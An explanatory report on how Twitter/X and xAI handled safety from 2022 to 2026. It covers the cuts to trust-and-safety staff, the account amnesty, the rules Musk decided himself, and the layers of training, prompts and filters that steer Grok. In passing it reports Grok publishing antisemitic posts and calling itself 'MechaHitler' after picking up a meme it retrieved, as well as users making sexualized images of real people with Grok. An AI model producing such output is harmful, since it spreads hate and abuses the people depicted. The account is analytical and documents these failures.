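# From Twitter's trust-and-safety cuts to Grok: how Elon Musk's companies have handled safety, 2022 to 2026

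## The companies, the owner and the ways a chatbot is controlled

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, bought the social network Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. In 2023 he also founded xAI, an AI company whose chatbot, Grok, answers questions in its own app and publicly on X. People have argued about safety at both companies ever since. At Twitter they argued about deep cuts to the staff who enforced the rules, the return of suspended accounts, and rules that Musk decided himself. At xAI they have argued about changes to Grok's instructions that the company called unauthorized, the antisemitic posts Grok published in July 2025, the departures of safety staff in 2026, and the sexualized images of real people that users made with Grok. The two records look alike, and Musk was involved in both companies throughout. It is harder to show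 whether the first record led to the second, or how, because for almost two years the companies were separate and made different things.

### One owner, several companies

Musk completed the purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and took the company private, so he no longer had to answer to public shareholders there. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its own public share offering, xAI dates from 2023, bought X's parent company with effect from 28 March 2025, and became part of SpaceX on 2 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the last deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX accounted for both mergers as deals "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the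 seller each time. Grok, X and the data centers are now in one SpaceX division, the AI segment.

SpaceX shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June 2026, as Gioino (2026) reported for Fortune. Musk holds a class of stock that carries ten votes a share, and SpaceX calculated shortly before the offering that he would have about 82.4% of the votes after it. That is enough to choose the whole board and to outvote any shareholders who dislike how he runs Grok. It also makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from certain governance requirements. SpaceX told investors it would use those exemptions.

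The AI company has changed its name twice. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported that the company's X account announced the first change in July 2026. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported that on 4 October, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", Musk said the company would become SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence. NPR used the new name in a headline on 23 November, in Huo (2026), *Virginia, Oregon sue Elon Musk's SpaceXSI over deepfake nonconsensual sexual images*. The company's own documents are inconsistent about its legal name. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives it as SpacexAI LLC, formerly xAI LLC, while SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from the same month, describes SpaceXAI as a trading name of xAI LLC. The name xAI covers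 the whole period with the least confusion.

### What a trust-and-safety department does

Trust and safety is the industry's term for the staff who write a platform's content rules, build its detection tools and enforce the rules. Policy staff turn a principle, such as a ban on harassment, into instructions precise enough for thousands of people to apply in the same way. Engineers build tools that match uploads against databases of known child-abuse images, score posts for how likely they are to break a rule, or help find networks of fake accounts. Content moderators, most of them contractors, then review what the tools flag and what users report. Knowledge of a language or of a country's politics matters most at this stage, because a slur in one place may be a joke in another. Other staff hear appeals against the moderators' decisions. Large platforms also tend to take advice from outside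 researchers and civil-society groups who notice a new kind of abuse before the company does.

A trust-and-safety department is easy to cut because the savings are immediate, while the harm comes later and nobody can trace it to the loss of a particular employee. This makes the effect of any cut hard to measure, including all of those at Twitter.

The same work goes on at the merged company. SpaceXSI's *Sr. Analyst, Safety Operations (Child Safety)*, a job advertisement, seeks someone to investigate complex cases, respond to urgent escalations, process appeals and audit automated decisions. The analyst must also recognize when to refer a case to the company's lawyers or to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. An advertisement shows only what a company wants done, not how many people do it. The analyst would also label data and give feedback that helps align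 Grok with the company's rules. In a company that owns both a social network and a chatbot, moderators' judgments can become training material for the chatbot, and a smaller department may supply less of it.

### The layers that steer Grok

Grok is a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, with ordinary software around it. The company can change Grok's behavior at several layers, which differ considerably in how long a change takes and how many people it requires.

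Training data is the deepest way to control a chatbot, and the slowest. In its summary of training content, SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 learned from more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, including X posts, scientific papers, legal documents and source code, as well as from images and video from X. The company also uses people's conversations with Grok, subject to their privacy settings, and says it leaves out the X data of users who have opted out. It screens the material for illegal content with keyword rules and classifiers, which are smaller programs that sort text or images into categories. The engineers who assemble the data make these choices, and a mistake is hard to undo because nobody can simply remove the influence of one batch of posts from a finished model. New choices also take a long time to reach the public. SpaceXAI gives January 2026 as the cutoff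 for the main body of data behind Grok 4.6, which it built on top of Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 came out only on 8 July.

Post-training follows this initial learning and shapes how the model behaves and what it refuses. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, some written by staff whom xAI calls tutors and many generated by earlier models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and the training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. In its current safety framework, xAI (2026) claims that ordinary post-training already makes its models tend to refuse malicious requests, even without data aimed at safety, and that it also trains them specifically to refuse. The company released Grok 4.6, which it made by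 further training Grok 4.5, on 12 August, five weeks after Grok 4.5. This suggests that correcting a model by retraining takes weeks, though the gap is a loose measure because work on Grok 4.6 may well have started before Grok 4.5 was released.

A system prompt is a set of standing text instructions that a chatbot receives before each user's message. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, an article in The Verge, explains that developers use it to direct the chatbot's responses. Changing it takes minutes and requires no retraining. Someone with access edits a few lines, and the new text then affects every answer given under that prompt. When users found a troublesome line in Grok's prompt in February 2025, xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said that "we immediately reverted it", as Fortune (2025) reported. This ease of editing is also risky, because a sentence added to fix one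 embarrassing answer can change answers to unrelated questions, and one person can make the edit alone unless the company requires a second.

Outsiders can read some of this text because xAI publishes prompts for the chat assistant and the account on X in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The repository is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove which prompts Grok is using at a given time. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that xAI was updating the repository by hand, and urged the company to automate the updates so that they happened whenever a new prompt went live.

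Grok's answers can also depend on live retrieval. Before it answers, Grok can search the web and X, and the software gives the model the results along with the question. SpaceX presents this to investors as a strength, saying that real-time access to X grounds Grok's output in "up-to-date knowledge and diverse viewpoints". Engineers at xAI decide when and where Grok searches, but X's users constantly write new posts for it to find, and X's moderators affect which posts remain. The quality of moderation on X can therefore directly affect Grok's answers without any retraining.

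A classifier can filter the user's request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) proposed both kinds of filter for questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, and the 2026 framework lists filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Both documents deal with catastrophic risks, so xAI may have filters for hate speech or sexual images that they don't mention. Engineers can usually tighten an existing filter quickly, but building a good one for a new kind of harm takes longer because somebody first has to collect and label examples.

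The last type of control is product limits, which determine who gets which feature, where and on what terms. xAI says it may reserve some functions for trusted partners or offer consumers less than it offers businesses. A company can also loosen limits on purpose. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes SpaceX's warning to investors about features built to be less reserved, including a "Spicy" mode in Imagine, the company's image and video generator, and an "Unhinged" voice mode. Managers can switch these features on or off without changing the model, and the framework also allows for a temporary shutdown of the whole system.

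As chief executive and controlling shareholder, Musk can order a change at any of these layers. The layers differ in how many people must carry out the order and how long they have to notice a problem or object. Retraining takes many people several weeks, while a prompt edit may take one person an afternoon. This is why so much of Grok's history depends on who could edit the prompt and who checked the edits.

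Safeguards are measures that stop harmful output. They include refusal training, filters on requests or answers, and restrictions on a product, and xAI also counts instructions in the system prompt. Outsiders learn about safeguards mainly from model cards and risk management frameworks. A model card is a developer's published account of one model's tests, risks and safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, reports tests for malicious use and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A risk management framework is a policy for all of a developer's models that sets out which severe risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold.

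xAI (2025) limited its framework of August 2025 to the same two categories. The version in force since 30 June 2026, now titled a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, names four domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation on a large scale. Hateful posts are not on that list, and neither are sexual images of real people, although the company says it may identify other risks. A model could therefore stay under every threshold for those four domains and still do most of the things for which Grok became notorious.

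### Grok in private and @grok in public

*Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for families, identifies three access points to the chatbot: the mobile app, the Grok website and the @grok account on X. In the app or on the website, the answer goes to the person who asked. On X, a user tags @grok in a post or reply, and the account answers in the thread, where anyone can read the answer and share it.

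The private Grok app and the public Grok account on X also run on different instructions. The Verge's article describes a set of system prompts specifically for the feature that lets X users tag Grok, so editing them may not change the private app, and a test of the app may miss a fault in the public account. The two can also run on different models. When SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it offered the model to programmers and office users first and said that the website, the mobile apps and X would get it later, so the newest model card did not yet describe the model in use on X. SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users across X and Grok in March 2026. About 117 million of them used Grok's AI features, a figure that includes both private chats and public replies.

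A bad answer in the Grok app is a model failure that may seriously harm the person who asked, or someone else if that person acts on it, but the app doesn't post it publicly. A bad answer from @grok is also a post on a social network. It reaches people who never asked for it, sometimes including the person it is about, and other users can repost it before anyone at the company has seen it. An investigation therefore has to cover both the model and the moderation of the post. It should establish whether the failure came from the training, the prompt, something the model retrieved or a missing filter, and also whether a rule forbade the post, whether a detector caught it, how long it stayed up and who took it down. The company needs to delete the post to stop it circulating, and separately correct the prompt or other cause so that the model doesn't write another like it.

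If anything, the comparison with moderation is generous to the company, which has more control over @grok than moderators have over a social network's users. Moderators deal with hundreds of millions of authors and mostly act after the fact. @grok is a single author that the company owns, and in principle the company could check each reply before it appears. Yet xAI lists public comments on X, along with its own testing and internal monitoring, among the ways it expects to notice serious incidents. Such comments can reveal a problem with a public reply only after it has been published.

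Grok is trained on posts from X and also searches them live, so its public replies, and what people say about it, can become source material for later answers. This happened within days of the antisemitic posts of July 2025. According to xAI's explanation, recorded by Willison, Grok 4 had no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by editing the prompt.

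## October 2022 to mid-2023: the cuts to Twitter's safety staff

When Musk bought Twitter, 4,062 people worked there on trust and safety, counting contractors. By the end of May 2023 there were 2,849, a drop of 30%, which is smaller than press coverage at the time suggested. The company supplied these figures under legal notice from an Australian regulator. Twitter kept most of the people who reviewed posts but lost most of the engineers who built their tools.

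### November 2022 to January 2023

Within days, Musk dismissed the chief executive, the finance chief and the senior lawyers. On Friday 4 November the company laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees, according to Michigan Public's *Twitter layoffs begin, sparking a lawsuit and backlash* (2022). Rappler later put the number of layoffs at about 3,700. Yoel Roth, who ran trust and safety, posted that his department had lost about 15% of its staff and that front-line moderators were the least affected. The US midterm elections were four days away, and Roth said election integrity remained a top priority. Jessica González of the campaign group Free Press was not reassured. She and the leaders of more than 40 other groups had met Musk that week, and she said he had promised them that he would keep and enforce Twitter's existing election rules.

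Twitter cut contractors next, and on Saturday 12 November many of them learned they had lost their jobs when they could no longer open Slack, the office messaging program. Employees who worked with them had no warning either, according to NECN's *Twitter cuts a large number of contract workers without giving internal teams*. Twitter gave no number, and estimates differ. The newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had cut 4,400 of 5,500 contractors, but the broadcaster CNBC, whose story NECN carried, had not confirmed this. In CBS News' *Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track abuse on Twitter*, Sarah Roberts, a content-moderation scholar who had worked at Twitter earlier that year, estimated that at least 3,000 had lost their jobs.

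Roth resigned that month, partly because he objected to Musk deciding content questions himself. The chief privacy, compliance and information security officers also resigned, as did hundreds of other employees after the layoffs. Roth had earlier posted that Twitter was, by some measures, safer under Musk, but on 29 November he told an interviewer that he no longer thought so and that too few people remained to do the safety work. The Express Tribune's *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk* (2022) also includes his estimate that about 2,200 people worldwide had worked on content moderation before the sale. He could not give a figure for after the sale because the company had switched off its staff directory.

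In December Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside experts who advised the company on users' safety. X later confirmed to the Australian regulator that no other advisory body had replaced it. Just after the purchase, Musk had announced a "content moderation council with widely diverse viewpoints". He said Twitter would make no major content decisions and restore no accounts until that council met, but Twitter began restoring accounts in November anyway.

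Twitter made another, smaller round of cuts on 6 January 2023. Alba and Wagner (2023), in *Twitter under Musk cuts more staff overseeing global content moderation*, reported from unnamed sources that at least a dozen people in Dublin and Singapore had lost their jobs, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region and the senior director of revenue policy. Teams dealing with misinformation policy, appeals and state media also lost staff. Ella Irwin, by then head of trust and safety, confirmed that Twitter had made cuts but disputed part of this account. She said that Twitter had merged some teams under one leader, dropped roles that lacked enough "volume", and added people to appeals. She also told Reuters, in a statement that Rappler published, that thousands of people in her department did content moderation and that Twitter had "not made cuts to the teams that do that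 work daily".

### The figures X gave Australia's regulator

For a year, the public had little information beyond estimates and assurances like these. In January 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published the company's answers to a legal notice from June 2023. The following figures come from eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
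|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The combined number of employed and contract moderators fell 13%, from 2,720 to 2,356. Safety engineering and public policy each lost nearly four people in five. So Roth's 15%, the 30% in the first row and the 80% in the second can all be correct. Roth was describing a single day's layoffs in his own department. The 30% covers seven months and includes contractors, resignations and the January cuts. The 80% applies only to engineers, who were such a small group that losing most of them barely changed the overall total.

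The New Daily (2023) reported that Twitter's whole workforce had fallen by 81%, from 8,000 to 1,500, by June 2023. (The 1,500 must leave out contractors, since X counted more contract moderators than that.) Twitter therefore lost safety engineers and public policy staff at about the same rate as everyone else. It doesn't seem to have singled them out, but it gave them no special protection either. It did largely protect its contract moderators.

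If Platformer's figures were right, the loss of 4,400 contractors in one weekend left Twitter with about 1,100 contractors of every kind, yet X counted 2,305 contract moderators alone the following May. Part of the explanation is that many of the contractors who lost their jobs were not moderators. Roberts pointed out in *Elon Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track hate and harmful posts* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022) that almost all moderators were contractors but plenty of contractors did other jobs. The Independent's *Elon Musk fires thousands of outsourced Twitter content moderators without warning* mentions engineering, real estate and marketing. But even if all the remaining contractors were moderators, 1,100 would be too few. Either the estimate of job losses was too high, or the original total of 5,500 left out some moderators who worked for outside firms, or Twitter took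 on many replacements before May. Roberts's lower figure of 3,000 job losses fits better, because it leaves 2,500 contractors, just enough to include the moderators X counted.

In the same table, X reported 111 trust and safety staff for the Asia-Pacific region in October 2022, contractors included, but 2,053 moderators, so the staff figure for that region cannot include moderators. If the same is true of the worldwide total, the 30% loss was entirely among people other than moderators. If the worldwide total does include moderators, the rest of the department shrank from 1,342 people to 493, a fall of 63%. Either way, staff other than moderators were cut by a much larger share than moderators were.

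Roth's estimate of 2,200 is lower than both X's 2,720 moderators and its 4,062 trust and safety staff. He gave it in an interview after he had left, and may have counted differently. The discrepancy matters little here, because both sources' figures for front-line staff are between 2,000 and 3,000. Irwin's statement is also reasonably accurate if read only as a remark about the January cuts, since thousands of moderators were still at work in May. It would be misleading as a description of the whole period, because the number of moderators Twitter employed directly fell by half.

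These figures are reliable only if X counted honestly and carefully, and there is some reason for caution. In *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, the release that accompanied the figures, eSafety said it gave X two extensions and still received several answers that were "incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant". X supplied some of the missing information after the deadline, and eSafety formally found that it had failed to comply. Even so, these were the first specific figures X had given on where the cuts fell, and it had little motive to exaggerate the cuts while defending its record.

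X said that in May 2023 it had no full-time staff dedicated solely to hateful conduct, and that it had none on the day of Musk's takeover either. A broader team had handled hateful conduct along with other subjects, so Musk did not abolish a dedicated hate-speech department.

### What the lost staff had done

Safety engineers build detection tools and keep them working. X's *DSA Transparency Report*, a later filing under EU law, describes the process. Some detectors are models trained on past violations, while others are simple rules based on keywords or behavior patterns. Before a new detector goes live, moderators check a sample of its decisions one by one. Afterward, staff watch for sudden changes in the number of posts it catches or the number of successful appeals, and engineers and data scientists find and correct the fault. With 55 engineers instead of 279, the existing detectors can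 keep running, at least for a while. But abusers change their vocabulary and methods, and far fewer people are left to notice that a detector has stopped working or to build one for a new kind of abuse. Fewer of the posts that need review then reach moderators, regardless of how many moderators there are.

X told eSafety that, as of May 2023, Twitter had no automatic tool for finding hateful conduct in direct messages and none designed to detect pile-ons, in which many accounts attack one person at once. Twitter may have lacked both tools before Musk arrived, but the cuts made it less likely that anyone would build them.

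The contractors who lost their jobs in the November cut included skilled technical staff, whom a count of moderators would leave out. One of them, Melissa Ingle, was a data scientist on the civic integrity team. For more than a year she had written algorithms to find political misinformation in the United States, Brazil, Japan, Argentina and other countries.

The January cuts reached people who decided hard cases or handled particular threats. A state-media team deals with government-controlled outlets, and site integrity staff look for networks of fake accounts, including government-run ones. A dozen people is a tiny fraction of a department of thousands, but a small specialist team may hold most of what a company knows about its subject, and contract moderators cannot easily take over its work.

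When Musk took over, Twitter had one trust and safety employee in Australia and three public policy staff, who dealt with governments, regulators and community groups. By May 2023 it had no one there in either role. X acknowledged that Twitter had no formal engagement with any First Nations organization from the time it lost its Australian staff until the end of May, although it said it had dealt with many First Nations organizations and individuals in earlier years.

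Outside researchers also lost their contacts at Twitter. WIRED's *Twitter's Moderation System Is in Tatters* (2022) described researchers who had spent years building relationships with Twitter's teams and now got no reply when they reported disinformation. The problem was especially acute in Brazil, where supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, were disputing the result of an election held days after the takeover. Staffing figures don't show this kind of loss, because a new hire may not have the former employee's contacts.

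### Musk's reasons and the company's assurances

On the day of the layoffs, Musk wrote, "Unfortunately there is no choice when the company is losing over $4M/day," and added that everyone who left had been offered three months' severance. He told staff that bankruptcy was possible and said he had sold Tesla shares to "save" Twitter. Jack Dorsey, a Twitter co-founder, partly supported him, apologizing for having let the company grow too quickly. Twitter had grown from about 2,000 employees in mid-2013 to around 7,500 at the end of 2021.

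Twitter's financial trouble was real, but some of it came from the purchase itself. Alba and Wagner reported that Musk had financed the $44 billion deal partly with almost $13 billion of debt, on which interest came to around $1.5 billion a year. The loss of $4 million a day in Musk's post comes to $1.46 billion a year, nearly the same sum, but he gave no breakdown, so one can't say how much of it was interest. Advertisers, who provided almost all of Twitter's revenue, were also leaving. General Motors and Pfizer had suspended their advertising within days of the takeover, and others followed, citing a rise in hate speech. A smaller safety department gave nervous advertisers another reason to stay away, which to some extent undercut the savings.

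The need to save money explains why Twitter cut so many jobs quickly, but not why it cut safety engineers at the same rate as the rest of the company while Musk was assuring advertisers and civil rights groups that Twitter would go on containing hate. On 4 November he posted, "Twitter's strong commitment to content moderation remains absolutely unchanged." That was close to true for contract moderators in the first seven months, but plainly false for the engineers whose tools those moderators relied on.

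### Moderator numbers after 2023

The later figures come from reports required by the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create and publish their moderation staffing. X reported 2,294 moderators in autumn 2023, close to the 2,356 it had given eSafety for May, so the two counts seem roughly comparable. By the spring 2024 report, the number had fallen to 1,849, as the trade publication Social Media Today noted. The European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024) put the reduction at almost 20% and said that X now covered seven EU languages instead of eleven. The Commission, which had opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, demanded internal documents about the cuts.

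X's report for April to September 2024 listed 1,275 moderators. According to Social Media Today, the number had recovered slightly to 1,352 in the autumn 2025 report, then fell to 1,059 in the report covering the second half of 2025. Social Media Today described some of these moderators as EU staff, but X has said that its moderators handle reports from around the world.

If the Australian and European counts are comparable, most of the reduction in front-line moderation happened well after the famous layoffs. Twitter lost 364 moderators in the first seven months under Musk. X lost another 1,235 between autumn 2023 and the end of 2025, more than half of those who remained. In its August 2025 risk assessment under the DSA, X (2025) partly explained how such reductions happen. It described weekly meetings to review incoming reports, backlogs and risk, after which it may move moderators to other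 work or remove them. This would explain weekly adjustments better than it explains a two-year decline.

The 2024 report also shows that the remaining moderators covered Europe's languages unevenly. Of the 1,275, X listed 1,117 with English as their primary working language, 69 with German, 67 with French and 15 with Spanish. One person had Italian as a primary language, and two more had it as a secondary one. X listed one person in all for Polish and nobody for Dutch. Its table of experience put 422 people in their first year in the role, though the table's rows add up to 1,329 rather than 1,275.

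## November 2022 to 2023: restored accounts and rules set by the owner

On 28 October 2022, Musk promised that a content moderation council would meet before Twitter made any major content decision or restored any account. He never convened it and instead decided contested questions himself, sometimes after polling Twitter's users. By June 2023, two successive heads of trust and safety had resigned.

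### Two polls and an amnesty

Musk brought back some well-known accounts without asking anyone. *Musk is running a new poll* (Hearing, 2022) lists the writer Jordan Peterson, the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene and the influencer Andrew Tate among them. Musk held a public poll on whether to restore the account of Donald Trump, whom Twitter had banned after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. About 15 million people voted, 51.8% of them in favor, and Musk restored the account on 19 November.

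Four days later he asked in a poll whether Twitter should offer "a general amnesty to suspended accounts", except those that had broken the law or "engaged in egregious spam". According to eNCA's *Musk announces 'amnesty' for banned Twitter accounts after poll*, 72.4% of 3.16 million voters said yes. Musk wrote that "the people have spoken" and that the amnesty would begin the following week.

Neither poll was a reliable measure of what users wanted. Fake accounts could vote, and turnout in the amnesty poll was under 1% of eNCA's figure of 450 million monthly users, many of whom may never have seen the question. Musk also made some decisions himself. He said at the time that he would not let the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones back, an exception his poll hadn't mentioned.

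Musk accused activist groups of breaking a deal over the missing council (Banares, 2022, *Elon Musk promises to reinstate suspended accounts*). Civil rights leaders said Musk was the one who had broken promises, and after Trump's return they urged large advertisers to stay away. The promise Musk posted on 28 October included no condition about what activists did.

Estimates of how many accounts Twitter restored vary widely. The best known is from Platformer's *Why some tech CEOs are rooting for Musk*, which 9to5Mac quoted as reporting that Twitter had begun restoring roughly 62,000 accounts with more than 10,000 followers each, including 75 with over a million. X later told Australia's regulator, eSafety, that Twitter had restored 6,103 accounts, which eSafety understood to mean accounts in Australia. If that is right, the worldwide total was probably well above 62,000, because Australia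 has a small share of Twitter's users.

Twitter had originally suspended 194 of the 6,103 restored accounts, about 3%, for hateful conduct. That is a smaller share than one might expect from the alarm over the amnesty, but the regulator's summary doesn't give the grounds for the other suspensions, which may have included harassment or threats.

X told eSafety that Twitter had performed a risk assessment on every restored account but had put none of them under additional scrutiny, for example by suspending them again after fewer violations. The assessments may have kept the worst accounts out, but they did not change how Twitter treated the accounts it restored. Staff also had little time to prepare. The Daily Wire, a conservative media company, wrote that employees had reportedly learned of the amnesty from Musk's tweets and scrambled to work out what his exceptions meant.

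### The flight tracker and the journalists

The amnesty followed a public vote, but Musk made other content and product decisions personally, outside the written rules or normal review.

In early November 2022, Musk pledged not to ban @ElonJet, an account on which a college student, Jack Sweeney, used public flight data to post the movements of Musk's private jet. Musk called the account a "direct personal safety risk" and presented leaving it up as proof of his commitment to free speech. Twitter suspended it early on 14 December. According to Fortune (2022), the company did not change its policy to forbid posting another person's current location until that afternoon. The Intercept (2022) found no such rule in an archived copy of the policy from the day before. Twitter briefly restored the account, then banned it again that evening.

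Musk said that a "crazy stalker" had followed a car carrying his son. The Intercept objected that he hadn't explained what this had to do with tracking an aircraft. But a ban on posting live locations is defensible, since a stalker can use them, and Twitter still let people post where someone had been on an earlier day. The problem was that Twitter suspended Sweeney before writing the rule, so he could not have obeyed it, and Musk had publicly told him that his account was safe.

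On Thursday Twitter suspended reporters from CNN, The New York Times, The Washington Post and other outlets, many of whom had written about the dispute. MPR News' *Twitter suspends several journalists who shared information about Musk's jet* (2022) reports that Musk denied retaliating, writing that "Criticizing me all day long is totally fine" but endangering his family was not. Ella Irwin, Roth's successor, said the policy had no exception for journalists. The new rule covered links to live flight data on other sites, and some of the reporters had linked to the tracker. Others said they had posted nothing of the kind. The Post's Drew Harwell published a screenshot of the tweet that Twitter had flagged, which, according to Engadget's *Twitter reinstates accounts of some suspended journalists and Mastodon*, reported that Twitter had suspended the account of Mastodon, a rival social network,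 for linking to @ElonJet's page there.

Musk then held another poll, on whether to lift the suspensions at once or after seven days. Almost 60% chose at once, and most of the accounts were back early on Saturday. One exception, according to DW's *Elon Musk restores Twitter suspended journalists' accounts* (2022), was Linette Lopez of Business Insider, who had written a series on alleged manufacturing faults at Tesla. The poll covered only the length of the suspensions, not whether the journalists had broken a rule, and the location rule stayed in force. Democracy Now!'s *Twitter Reinstates Accounts of Journalists Who Reported on Elon Musk* (2022) noted that Twitter still required the journalists to delete the offending tweets or appeal before posting again.

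### The ban on links to rival networks

On Sunday 18 December 2022, Twitter announced that it would no longer allow "free promotion" of seven other networks: Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon, Truth Social, Tribel, Nostr and Post. O'Brien and Hannon (2022), in *Elon Musk's Twitter says users can no longer link to 'prohibited platforms'*, reported that the ban also covered link-listing services such as Linktree and workarounds such as spelling out "instagram dot com". Twitter didn't explain why it had left out TikTok and LinkedIn.

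The same day, Twitter suspended Paul Graham, a venture capitalist who had supported Musk's changes. Mollman (2022) reported that Graham had called the policy "the last straw" and told his followers they could find a link to his Mastodon profile on his website.

Almost at once, Twitter deleted its announcement of the ban, and Musk said the company would suspend only accounts whose "primary" purpose was to promote competitors. He apologized and said, "Going forward, there will be a vote for major policy changes." Twitter's safety account then polled users on the narrower rule, and The Independent's *Elon Musk bans Twitter users* reported that at least 85% of early votes opposed it. It isn't clear who drafted the ban, but Musk took responsibility for it.

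In another poll started at the same time, Musk asked whether he should step down as chief executive and promised to abide by the result. Early results were 56% in favor. The company announced a successor, Linda Yaccarino, the following May.

### The reach of Musk's own posts

Twitter's main feed ranked posts partly by how well an author's tweets usually performed, and had limits to stop any one account from flooding it. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on interviews and internal documents, described how Musk got around both in February 2023. He and President Biden had each tweeted support for the same Super Bowl team. Biden's tweet drew nearly 29 million impressions and Musk's about 9.1 million. Musk flew back to the San Francisco area that night, and about 80 people worked on the problem. His deputies had told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't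 fix it.

Platformer reported that by Monday afternoon, new code exempted Musk's tweets from the usual filters and multiplied their ranking score by 1,000. Users complained that his posts filled their feeds. Twitter then lowered the multiplier but didn't remove it.

The engineers did have a technical question to investigate, because by some internal estimates Musk's tweets were appearing only about half as often as the ranking model should have shown them. But Platformer's sources said that the multiplier applied only to Musk, whereas an ordinary repair would have corrected the model for every account with the same fault.

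Musk denied the story. According to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*, he said that six months of data on his likes and views disproved it, and that a brief bug had given replies the same prominence as ordinary tweets. The reporters stood by their account. eSafety also asked X how it treated tweets from paying subscribers, and X answered that no accounts were artificially or manually amplified.

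On 31 March Twitter published its recommendation code, which included a category named "author_is_elon". *Elon Musk's tweets get their own category in Twitter's algorithm* (Capelouto, 2023) reports that engineers said they used it only to collect statistics, and that Musk said he hadn't known about it. The category doesn't show whether Twitter was boosting Musk, because a team would need one to measure his reach either way. The bug Musk described could explain why his replies filled people's feeds, but not the detail in Platformer's report. The boost therefore remains a well-sourced allegation that the company denies, whereas the other three decrees were public.

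### "What Is a Woman?"

Since 2018 Twitter's rules had forbidden "targeted misgendering or deadnaming", meaning harassing transgender people by deliberately using the wrong gender or a former name. In April 2023 the company quietly deleted that line (Ortutay, 2023, *Twitter doesn't have a policy against deadnaming transgender people anymore*). It also said it would put warning labels on some potentially hateful tweets that it would previously have removed. Yet Irwin told The Wall Street Journal that Twitter would still act against targeted misgendering (The Desk, 2023, *Twitter top safety executive Ella Irwin resigns*).

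The Daily Wire tested this with *What Is a Woman?*, a documentary critical of the idea of gender identity. Its co-chief executive, Jeremy Boreing, said on 1 June that Twitter had offered to sell the company a package that included a dedicated page and promotion to every user. By his account, Twitter withdrew the offer after seeing the film, citing two instances of misgendering, and said it would limit the film's reach. He said the Daily Wire declined to edit out the misgendering. Racket News' *Meet the New Twitter, Same as the Old Twitter?* (2023) described both scenes as showing other people's words in real disputes, one about a local councilperson and the other about a Canadian divorce.

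Five hours after Boreing complained, Musk called the decision "a mistake by many people at Twitter" and said the film was "definitely allowed". He added that refusing to use someone's preferred pronouns was "at most rude" and broke no laws. The staff's label was still on the film when it went out that night but came off early on Friday. Musk then recommended the film to his 140 million followers. In a reply that Public quoted, he said the only remaining limit was that Twitter would not place the film next to advertising. By 21 June the film had more than 185 million views, according to Fortune (2023).

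### Why Roth and Irwin left

Roth resigned on 10 November 2022, before any of these four decrees, but his reasons applied to them too. In WHYY's *Twitter's former safety chief warns Musk is moving fast and 'breaking things'*, he said he had written down "red lines" when Musk took over, one of which was that he would stay only while decisions followed Twitter's policies. At first they often did. When Musk wanted to restore the Babylon Bee, a satirical site that Twitter had suspended for misgendering an official, Roth convinced him that making an exception would make enforcement inconsistent. Musk restored the account after Roth left. But Musk also launched an $8 subscription that gave buyers the blue check mark, a sign that Twitter had verified someone's identity. Roth's team had warned at length that impersonators would abuse it. They did, and Roth quit the next day.

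Roth argued more broadly that a Twitter "ruled by dictatorial edict rather than by policy" no longer needed someone in his job, according to a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post (2022). A safety department's advice has influence because the written rules also bind the company's leaders. Once the owner decides each dispute as he sees fit, staff can't tell users what Twitter allows, and the head of the department can only carry out decisions and defend them.

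Roth's argument fits disputed cases well, but it is exaggerated if applied to the whole department. According to his own testimony to Congress, *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD* (Roth, 2023), Twitter removed nearly 600,000 accounts for child sexual exploitation and more than 33,000 for promoting terrorism or violent extremism in the second half of 2021. None of the four decrees concerned that work, and someone has to do it whoever owns the company.

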